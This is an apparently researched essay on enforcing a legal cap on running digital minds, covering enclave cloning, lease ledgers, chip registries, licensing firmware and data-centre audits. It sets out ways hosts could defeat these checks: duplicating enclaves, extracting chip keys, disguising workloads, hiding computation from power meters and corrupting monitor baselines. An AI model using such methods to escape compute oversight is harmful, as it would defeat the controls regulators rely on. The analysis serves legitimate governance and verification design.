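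SGX prevents some kinds of copying. A host cannot duplicate a running enclave's memory, and a file that an enclave encrypts for its own later use can be decrypted only on the same machine. However, every enclave on that machine that has loaded the same program can decrypt it. A runtime for minds must therefore never save the mind file's key to disk, and every new enclave must request the key from the authority.

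Protected virtual machines have the same gap. An auditor may check one and find nothing wrong while the software that manages the server starts a second one alongside it. Gloria Z points out that neither machine can detect the other, and estimates that a data centre with 10,000 accelerators could use 1 per cent of its capacity to perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is a threshold in an AI treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A hundred H100s, or 1 per cent of such a data centre, are too few to run one of Hanson's uploads but could run a great many artificial minds.

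Many enclave programs already use a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only increase. Each time a program saves its state to a file, it raises the counter and writes the new number into the file. When the program restarts, it compares the file's number with the counter and rejects the file if the file's number is lower. This stops a host from restoring an old state, such as a payment program's memory from before it spent the money.

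But a duplicate can start from the newest state. If a host starts two enclaves from the same file at the same moment, the file's number matches the counter for both, so both run. The counter shows whether a file is current, but not how many enclaves have opened it. A cap forbids the two enclaves from running at the same time, but not one after the other, because then the second continues from where the first left off and there is only ever one instance.

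Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 published applications and found 14 vulnerable to duplication. Three of these used counters, which protected them from being rolled back to an old state but not from being duplicated. The other 11 had no protection against either. Nine of the 14 were databases or similar stores, which, like a digital mind, keep a large, constantly changing state.

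For a cap, 14 in 72 is an underestimate. Briongos and colleagues called an application vulnerable only if an attacker could gain something by duplicating it, and they marked the problem as not applicable for 46 of the others, including all seven machine-learning applications. But a cap forbids an extra copy of a model even if it does the model's users no harm. By that standard, only 12 of the 72 had a defence. Eleven relied on a trusted outside party, and one reserved every counter on the machine when it started, which blocked duplicates but left no counters for any other program. That method would not help most hosts today, because SGX machines in the cloud no longer offer hardware counters.

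*ODYSSEY* (2026), which presents a system for keeping blockchain records confidential, acknowledges that a host can create several identical enclaves on one machine and leaves protection against this to future work.

### Detecting a twin from inside

The 2023 paper also introduced CloneBuster, which lets an enclave check for duplicates of itself. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the chip share. Each enclave fills a particular part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long the data takes to read back. Enclaves running the same program use the same part, so they keep pushing out each other's data, and the resulting delays reveal the duplicates.

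CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99 in tests where another program was using the cache heavily. The F1 score combines the share of duplicates that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4 per cent. Briongos and colleagues also showed how to extend it to allow a set number of copies and raise an alarm only when there are more.

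CloneBuster could help enforce a cap on a single machine, as long as the approved runtime stops when the alarm sounds. But if an alarm paused a mind, even a 1% false alarm rate would be serious, because a single check of a million lawful minds would wrongly pause 10,000 of them. CloneBuster also relies on a cache that both copies share, so it cannot detect a copy on another computer.

An enclave can learn about other computers only from messages, and the host controls its network connection. The absence of messages from a second copy therefore doesn't prove that none is running, because the host may have blocked them. Something outside the host's control has to keep the count, and every instance has to check with it before starting. A group of enclaves on different machines can keep the count, but a host might duplicate the group while setting it up. Briongos and colleagues describe two such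 systems. One avoids this duplication with a trusted administrator and the other with a blockchain, so both still depend on something outside the group.

Briongos and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle because trusted outsiders are hard to find. It is a smaller obstacle for a cap, since the law that sets the cap can also establish an authority to count the instances.

### A ledger of leases

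*ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed to let cloud companies start and stop copies of a customer's program while the customer is offline, without exceeding a limit the customer has set. The design would need few changes to enforce a legal cap of N instances instead.

The authority keeps a ledger that records, for each instance, an identifier, the key the authority shares with the instance's enclave, a status and, as with a renewable floating licence, when the lease ends. Part of the identifier comes from the shared key, and every enclave gets a new key when it attests, so two enclaves that look identical to the chip have different entries in the ledger.

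To start an instance, the host loads an approved runtime, and the enclave attests to the authority that this runtime is loaded. The authority records the request in its ledger and counts the entries for instances that may still be running. If there are fewer than the cap of N, it sends the enclave the key to the mind file and the time at which its lease ends. Otherwise, the request waits. The authority handles requests one at a time so that two can't both claim the last free place. If its computer crashes partway through a request, a replacement reads the ledger and sends the same key to the same enclave again, which does not create a second instance.

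A host may say that it has paused a mind when it has not. In the system that Soriente and colleagues built, the ledger marks the entry "to be suspended" but keeps counting it until the lease runs out and the enclave has to stop. The place then becomes free. The authority could free it sooner if the runtime itself sent a signed message confirming that it had saved the mind, wiped the key and stopped. A paused mind needs a free place to resume, just as a new mind needs one to start.

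The ledger should also record which saved state of each mind is the latest, so that the authority does not release the key for an older one by mistake. This record replaces the hardware counter. *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud*, a shorter account of *ReplicaTEE*, notes that a counter on one machine is unsuitable for a service that runs on many. If an instance is lost in an accident, the authority could still approve an older backup to replace it.

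**Moving.** A mind that starts on the new computer before it stops on the old one briefly runs as two instances. To prevent this, the old enclave should save the mind and stop, and the authority should then close the old instance's entry before the new enclave receives the key. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a similar system called TALOS. In TALOS, an enclave can restart on the new machine only if it has a valid token for the move and a place in a registry, and the registry marks the old instance as finished. If the connection fails during a move, the mind should remain in storage until somebody completes the transfer.

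When an instance is ended, the ledger marks its entry "to be deleted", counts it until the lease expires and then removes it. The host may keep the encrypted file, which cannot run without its key.

The ledger is a target because anyone who can alter it can create places at will. Soriente and colleagues spread theirs over several computers that have to agree on every change. The system can tolerate one computer out of three, or two out of five, being faulty or under an attacker's control. An authority could put the computers in different institutions so that no single official could add an entry.

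The prototype was fast enough for a large population. Attesting a new enclave took about 260 milliseconds, not counting the time to contact Intel's own checking service, and a renewal took less than one. With three computers, the ledger handled up to 9,800 renewals a second, which would be enough for 35 million one-hour leases:

9,800 × 3,600 ≈ 35 million

### What a one-hour lease means in practice

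Suppose that every lease lasts an hour. An instance renews its lease at noon, and a moment later the authority discovers that its owner obtained the permit by fraud. The authority sends an order to stop, but the host blocks it. The instance can keep running until its lease expires at one o'clock. If it runs at 1,000 times human speed, it will have about 1,000 hours of experience in that time, or about 42 days.

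The cap still holds during that hour because the ledger keeps counting the revoked instance. The next mind in the queue has to wait until one o'clock, so there are never more than 100 instances running. But if the authority revoked the lease because the host was torturing the mind, the torture could continue for 42 subjective days.

A shorter lease would stop the mind sooner but require more renewals. The table shows the longest possible delay and the load on a ledger with a million instances, assuming each renews once per lease.

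| Length of lease | Extra time at human speed | Extra time at 1,000 times human speed | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 2.7 years | 12 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 42 days | 278 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 17 hours | 16,700 |

One-minute leases for a million minds would overload the 2018 prototype, though an authority could surely afford a bigger one. The bigger problem with short leases is that a network fault can pause lawful minds. Suppose a cable fails at two o'clock and cuts off a law-abiding host for three hours. With one-hour leases, all its minds must stop by three and stay paused until at least five. They feel nothing while paused, but a mind that normally runs at 1,000 times human speed falls at least 83 subjective days behind equally fast minds elsewhere. With one-minute leases, even a two-minute fault would pause every mind on the site.

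If a mind's lease lapses through no fault of its own, the ledger should keep its place. Otherwise, a mind in the queue might take it before the cable is repaired. Restarting could also be slow, because the Weight Custody Manifest requires a runtime to stop and wipe its key when its authorization lapses, and the enclave then has to obtain the key again. The prototype could start at most 85 enclaves a second, so restarting a million minds at that rate would take more than three hours. If the runtimes kept their keys while paused, renewing all the leases would take less than two minutes, but the authority would have to rely on the software not to use the keys during the pause.

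The length of the lease could also depend on the mind's speed. A mind at human speed could have a six-week lease, which would give it the same 42 days of experience and let it survive almost any network failure. But if the host stopped cooperating, the mind's place under the cap might stay occupied for the full six weeks.

Every version of the scheme needs a clock that the host cannot slow down. Soriente and colleagues used one that SGX provided at the time, while the Agentic AI Foundation leaves whoever deploys the Weight Custody Manifest to find one. The runtime could also count the steps it has computed and stop after 42 subjective days' worth, whatever the clock shows. That would limit how much a revoked mind could think, but not when it could do so. A host could freeze the enclave until the ledger had given the mind's place to somebody else, then let the mind use up its remaining steps.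 During that time, the number of running instances would exceed the cap by one.

### When the host has the machine to itself

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers have physically compromised current enclaves from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel (2025) maintains that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. That is reasonable for most customers, whose cloud provider keeps its servers locked up and has a reputation to lose. Under a cap, however, the host is the party that might cheat, and it has physical access to the servers.

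Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine enclave or from somebody who has extracted the chip's key. With the chip's key, a host could pass off an unprotected computer as an enclave and receive the key that decrypts a mind file. A single lease would be enough, because once the host had decrypted the file, it could run more copies on a runtime that never contacted the ledger. The ledger would still show one lawful instance with a perfect record of renewals.

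The authority can make this less profitable, first by giving each mind file its own key. If the ledger records which chip holds each lease, the authority can also refuse a request for more minds than that chip could run. SGX's original attestation scheme would have prevented this check, because Intel designed it to hide which machine had signed a report so that nobody could track users. The authority can also refuse leases to chips with a known flaw. Fixing the flaw with a software update takes the host an afternoon, but if the flaw is in the hardware, the host may have to buy new chips, and a strict authority could pause a large part of the lawful population.

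Attestation also depends on trusting the companies that make the chips. Gloria Z regards this as the hardest part to accept, because anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports for a chip that does not exist. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so another government might not believe their certificates and might suspect that Washington could obtain false ones for its own hosts.

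Leases are therefore most useful against hosts that would alter software or underreport their instances but would not tamper with a chip. That probably includes most companies that could lose a licence. A host that breaks an enclave can run as many copies as its computers can hold, so the authority also needs to know who owns the chips.

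## Registering chips and licensing them to compute

Hardware controls apply whatever software a host runs, so they can still work against a host that has broken an enclave. An authority could keep a registry of who holds each accelerator and where. It could also require chips that stop computing unless it keeps renewing their licenses. Parts of a registry already exist, because the United States is trying to keep its best chips out of China. Nobody yet sells an accelerator that needs a regulator's permission to run.

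### Where accelerators come from

Very few companies can make an advanced accelerator. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names Samsung and Intel as its only rivals at that level in 2023. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

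So few high-end AI chips are made for data centres that an authority could register them all without burdening the makers of phones or cars. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent, or one in 400,000, of all chips produced as of 2023.

For brain emulations, it may be best to start registration with the memory makers. Hanson's upload would fill the memory of about 1,560 H100s but use little of their processing power, so a host's memory purchases are a better guide than its processors to how many emulations it could run. The three firms that make this memory also make most ordinary server memory.

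This concentration may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari finds that some experts think China is generations behind in lithography, while others think its newest chips are close to recent Western designs. A registry that relies on TSMC's cooperation would miss chips made in factories outside the scheme.

### Following a chip to the data centre

A registry would resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium. The factory gives each accelerator a number and enters it in the registry. When a company sells the chip, it stays on the seller's account until the buyer confirms delivery. The buyer then records which building it is in. The authority deletes a scrapped chip only after an inspector has seen it destroyed. With these records, the authority can compare each host's chips with its leases and question a host that has 10,000 accelerators but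 reports only three minds.

The entries are only as honest as the owners who make them, but a location check can test one of them. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with the secret key it uses for attestation and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

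200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000

Radio signals travel faster than light does through fibre, so an authority that suspects a radio link should allow for 1,500. Checks from several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner might cheat a location check. Delaying the reply doesn't help much, since it only makes the chip look farther away and the authority can assume the worst. A private line faster than the public internet can make the chip look closer than it is. The most serious attack is to extract the chip's key and load it into another chip at the approved site, which then replies in place of the missing one. Checks over the internet also conflict with the practice of keeping the most sensitive computers off it.

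Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China. But the check might not reveal that a host had moved a thousand accelerators from a registered data centre to a warehouse across town.

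### What smugglers have done to export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have tried to evade the controls ever since. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a reported case in which a smuggler created a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller. The company showed the chips to inspectors in a nearby data centre, and the smuggler then sent them to China. According to the report, a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to set up, while exposing one can take years. An ordinary registry would have listed the chips at the correct address on the day of the inspection, but repeated location checks would have exposed the move.

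A better-financed buyer is harder to deal with. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington had blocked sales to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The sellers needed no export licence because, on paper, the buyer was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

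A registry could have blocked those later deliveries, because every transfer would have needed the authority's approval, but it would not have revealed who was behind the company in 2023. An authority enforcing a cap would have the same trouble identifying a host that bought chips through ten apparently unrelated firms, each with a plausible number of minds.

Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged smuggling to China before. McGuire found his answers about how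 many chips went to Megaspeed evasive. Huang also conceded in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company can stop smuggling alone.

In an older estimate, from 2025, CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled into China during 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could hold only about 90 of Hanson's uploads, so smuggling on this scale could make little difference to a cap on emulations. It could ruin a cap on artificial minds, because the same chips would fill 17,500 eight-chip servers. If each server ran a hundred virtual friends, as in Shiller's example, that would make 1.75 million artificial minds.

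In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and similar chips. It also alleged that workers in the wider network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A false label may get a chip past customs, but it would not change the key inside the chip.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can check where the company's chips are. It began as an optional service that customers installed themselves, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out accelerators) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires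 Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system locates chips using server data and communication delays, and covers more than 100,000 of them. By comparison, Nvidia sells millions of accelerators a year.

Congress is close to making a check like this a legal requirement. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On the day of Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. McGuire expects Congress to pass all three by the end of the year.

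In March, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that they could meet them. The bill may not require electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version under which the department could accept periodic inspections instead, and objects that owners who expect an inspector can move things beforehand. The act also covers only chips abroad, which is a bigger problem for a cap because a host in Texas could still keep its accelerators anywhere.

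### Firmware that runs out of permission

Licensing would make a stolen chip stop working, which tracking alone does not do. The quickest way to add licensing is to change the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) think it may be possible to update existing accelerators so that they need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. They discuss this in *Part II*, the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA.

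In what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip can run without a constant connection to the authority that licenses it. The authority issues a licence for a certain amount of work, carrying the chip's number, the licence's own serial number and the authority's digital signature. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that its owner cannot alter. The chip's number prevents the owner from using the licence on a second chip, and the serial number prevents its reuse on the same one. A meter counts the work, and when the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

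The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, electricity or time. An H100 already has counters for several of these. James Petrie, who has published designs for firmware and hardware licensing, prefers clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work) because they are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with.

This method needs little or no new hardware, and it could work on chips already in use. But the owner has to install the update, and the authority would need attestation to check that the old firmware is gone. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for a meter against a determined opponent, because engineers designed them to find faults. Manufacturers may also resist. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's position that its chips have no remote off-switches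 and should not be required to have them.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's hardware design spreads the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. Each block holds a usage allowance and counts it down as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block halts its piece of logic, and the resulting errors make the chip useless. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number and accepts only a new licence that the authority has signed for that number, so a licence cannot be reused.

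As Ansari summarises the design, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would take up at most half a per cent of them:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip. But Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for the defences that bank cards need, for example against thieves who read a secret key from tiny changes in power use. The blocks are also spread across the chip's surface without a protective case.

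Theft of the authority's signing key is more worrying. The thief could license every chip in the world, and the authority could not replace the key unless the chips carried a spare public key, because the factory permanently fixes the matching public key in each block. The key is dangerous even when an honest authority holds it, because the holder can switch off every computer that uses the chips.

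The blocks add little to the cost of a chip, but they require a new design, and nobody can add them to a chip that has already left the factory. They measure only how much the chip computes, so they can stop a chip but not a particular mind.

### A guard in a sealed case

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, go further by adding a second processor, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor, to inspect the accelerator's work. In the version they favour, this processor controls all data entering and leaving the accelerator, possibly by replacing the network card. It can add up the work of many accelerators without double-counting, and it can block jobs that break the rules. A sealed case around both processors either shows that somebody has opened it or, in a stricter version, permanently disables the accelerator when somebody tries.

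Of the three designs, only flexHEG could count minds instead of operations. The guarantee processor can run any program, so an authority could program it to load a mind file only with a current lease from the ledger. Petrie and Aarne did not design it for this, and the check would work only if software were labelled truthfully. A host could disguise a mind as a weather model, and nobody knows how to recognise a mind from its arithmetic alone.

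The cost of these controls is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 per cent rise in cost in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations demanded it and 20 per cent with strong political backing, but these figures are targets, not measurements. Ansari says nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a sealed case would hinder cooling and repairs, and that even rare false alarms would be a nuisance in a cluster of thousands of chips. If a false alarm destroyed one of the 1,560 chips holding an emulation, the mind would lose any recent experience stored on that chip unless the host had a backup.

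### Who could break the locks, and when they might exist

Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Companies trying to save on fees would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or the licence check, which existing methods can deal with. Well-funded criminals could buy equipment to disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a licence. A state's laboratory could rewire chips with an ion beam, but only one at a time, so the more serious danger from states is a back door added at the factory. Rewiring 1,560 chips to run one illegal emulation would make little sense, but rewiring eight to run a hundred artificial minds might be worthwhile.

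Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware control in April 2026. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a cap.

| Control | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls; inspections of data centres | Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist |
| Chip registry; location checks by software; licences that use existing security features | Near-term | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
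| Meters on the chip; off-switches; flexHEG | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Licences that several governments must sign | Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it |

Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop controls built into the chip, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of these chips were in use. If the firms started in January 2027, enough of them would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. On Shiller's loose definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by then. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready by 2027, in time for the current boom in data-centre construction, but that now looks very unlikely.

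### Why a limit on operations is a loose limit on minds

Suppose the authority licenses 2.6 × 10^21 operations, about a month's work for one H100. Leaving memory aside, one of Hanson's uploads could use them to live for a month at human speed. A hundred uploads could live for the same month at a hundredth of that speed, or one could live through a month of experience in about seven hours. The meter would record the same total in all three cases, but the count under a cap would be a hundred in the second case and one in the others.

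For emulations, it is better to meter the time chips are switched on than their clock cycles. An upload fills the same 1,560 chips however slowly it thinks, so if the authority allowed 1.56 million H100s to be switched on at once, they could hold at most 1,000 uploads. A cap on clock cycles would be easier to cheat, since a host might slow the chips down to make a month's allowance last a year. Neither method helps much with artificial minds, because a hundred virtual friends on one server can use the same eight chips for the same hour as one.

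Better software loosens the limit further. Ansari notes that developers need less computation each year for a given level of ability, so an allowance that permits a thousand artificial minds this year may permit several thousand before long. The authority could keep cutting the allowance, but the same chips are also used to forecast the weather and design drugs, and a simple meter does not show which chips are running minds. Ansari cites a warning that tightening limits enough to catch miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

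### Old chips and ordinary servers

A hardware licensing scheme would not cover accelerators already sold. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this stock grows with each year of delay, which makes firmware updates and add-on devices especially valuable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would displace chips without them from the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin work. This estimate is reassuring if the aim is to control who can train the best models, because old chips soon become too slow to compete.

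It is much less reassuring for a cap. An H100 will hold as much of a mind in 2035 as it does today and run it at the same speed. It will use more electricity than newer chips for the same work, but a host whose illegal mind earns good money can pay the bill. The authority could set a date after which nobody may run an accelerator without a licence, and either retrofit old chips or buy them back. That would work for chips whose owners the authority can identify.

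Ordinary processors are a bigger gap, because an upload can run on them without accelerators. A common server with two processors can hold a terabyte of memory and perform very roughly 10^13 operations a second. About 125 such servers would have enough memory for Hanson's upload and, at peak speed, could run it as fast as a human thinks. At 1 per cent of peak speed, which is what the brain simulation in Shenzhen achieved, the upload would run at about an eightieth of human speed. Thousands of banks, universities and hospitals already own that many servers.

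## Auditing data centres to count running minds

A host may register every accelerator it owns and still run forbidden minds on some of them, so the authority has to audit what the machines are doing. It could calculate the site's total computing capacity, subtract the use the host can account for, and work out how many minds could run on the remainder.

### Balancing the books

The calculation is

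most minds a site could hide = (capacity − verified work) ÷ footprint

Capacity is the number of accelerators on the site. Verified work is the number the auditor knows to be busy with other tasks, including running lawful minds. The footprint is the number one more mind would need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose similar accounting for treaties that limit the training of large AI models. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let outsiders check it, and show that too little chip time remained for a violation.

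Suppose that a site has 100,000 accelerators and the audit is accurate to 1 per cent. If each mind needs one chip, the site could hide a thousand of them:

100,000 × 0.01 ÷ 1 = 1,000

The same gap is too small for even one of Hanson's uploads, which needs about 1,560 H100s, but it has room for 12,500 virtual friends if every eight-chip server can run a hundred of them.

The auditor should balance the books at least daily, because a gap of 1 per cent over a year could mean 1,000 extra minds all year or 100,000 extra minds for three and a half days. Idle machines also need checking. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, so a host can plausibly claim that much of its capacity was idle. The auditor has to treat that capacity as unexplained until something confirms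 the claim.

Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts like these for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium, they add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract shipments and the closing stock, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects an error of about 1 per cent at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The accounts could be out by that much even if no plutonium had been diverted, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and frequent visits.

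An auditor of minds would have the same trouble with large sites, where a small percentage error can hide many minds. Inspectors can also discover missing plutonium months later by weighing what is left, but computing time leaves nothing to weigh, so an auditor could not discover unrecorded use in the same way.

Most research on such audits has had an easier target. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is what developing a leading AI model takes. A thousand unexplained chips at a large site may not matter much for that purpose, but they matter a great deal when enforcing a cap on running minds.

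### Bills, cameras and meters

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic, for billing. Ansari considers these records usable for regulation today, but points out that they do not extend across companies or to computers that a firm runs for itself. They would help to catch a customer that rents more capacity than its declared minds need, but not a host that runs illegal minds itself, because it doesn't bill itself for them.

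Cameras and inspections can establish how much computing capacity a data centre has, though cameras cannot show what its chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count a site's chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors should look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and compare the electricity readings with the heat the site gives off.

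Electricity use gives some indication of how much computation a data centre is doing, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, the most energy-intensive operations they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Even when the auditor knows the number format of the declared work, energy per operation varies by a factor of two. A host can do its declared work using less energy than the auditor expects, then use the difference for hidden computation without making the meter reading look wrong.

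In their worst case, the declared work fills 42 per cent of the machine's time. The host uses the other 58 per cent for hidden work in a simpler number format, which runs twice as fast:

0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the whole machine could do in the declared format. That is an upper limit, and a host may not be able to reach it in practice, but a schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 41 per cent. With all the restrictions they considered in place, including letting the auditor rerun the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. At the site with 100,000 accelerators, that would still leave room for 5,900 one-chip minds.

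Testing memory may work better than testing power, because a mind has to stay in memory however slowly it thinks. Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor could send a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then check that the cluster can return it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a host that returned all of it promptly would have no room for a large hidden mind. The host could save the mind to disk during the test and restart it afterwards, but it would have to do so at every unannounced test, and the auditor could test often enough to make this seriously inconvenient.

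### Recognising a workload from outside

Workload classifiers infer what a chip is doing from measurements such as its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, on data from users who were not trying to hide anything. With a 5 per cent error rate, a classifier would mislabel 5,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, which is too many for a census.

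Experiments in 2026 did better, even against some operators who cheat. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into nine types of Nvidia chip to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. But the host's software reads these sensors, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that a host could replay old readings from authorised work while the chip does something else. They therefore clamped a separate probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their classifier separated training, inference (the use of a trained model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen.

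Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes small updates to the model with a lot of ordinary inference, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a special rule raised that rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

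These results are of limited use for enforcing a cap. Training stands out because the chip's power briefly dips whenever the software updates the model. An artificial mind that holds conversations without changing its weights produces no such dip and may look just like any chatbot. An emulation may resemble other large scientific simulations. There is no agreed example of a digital mind to train a classifier on.

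*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that avoids this last problem. The auditor records the chip's current while the chip does the work the host has declared, and a monitor then flags anything that looks different, so the auditor does not need to know what the forbidden work looks like. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

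If a probe on each of 100,000 accelerators raised false alarms at that rate, the authority would get more than 11,000 an hour:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400

The rate is very uncertain because it is estimated from a single alarm, but it would have to be thousands of times lower before inspectors could follow up every case. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

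A host could also corrupt the recording of normal work. The monitor sets its alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples of permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 18 samples of training into these, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised hidden run. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to be certain that no forbidden mind was running while they made the recording. If the declared work is running a hundred virtual friends, an undeclared extra one will also look very much like the permitted work.

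### Network taps and random checks

An auditor can monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre instead of monitoring its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that sits on every external data connection. The device hashes all the traffic and passes only the hashes to the auditor, while the host keeps the traffic itself. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data and show which declared work it came from. The host cannot invent a new record then, because its hash would not match.

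The device also rewrites the parts of each message where a host could hide a signal, and evens out the timing of the messages. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let the host check that only hashes reach the auditor. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

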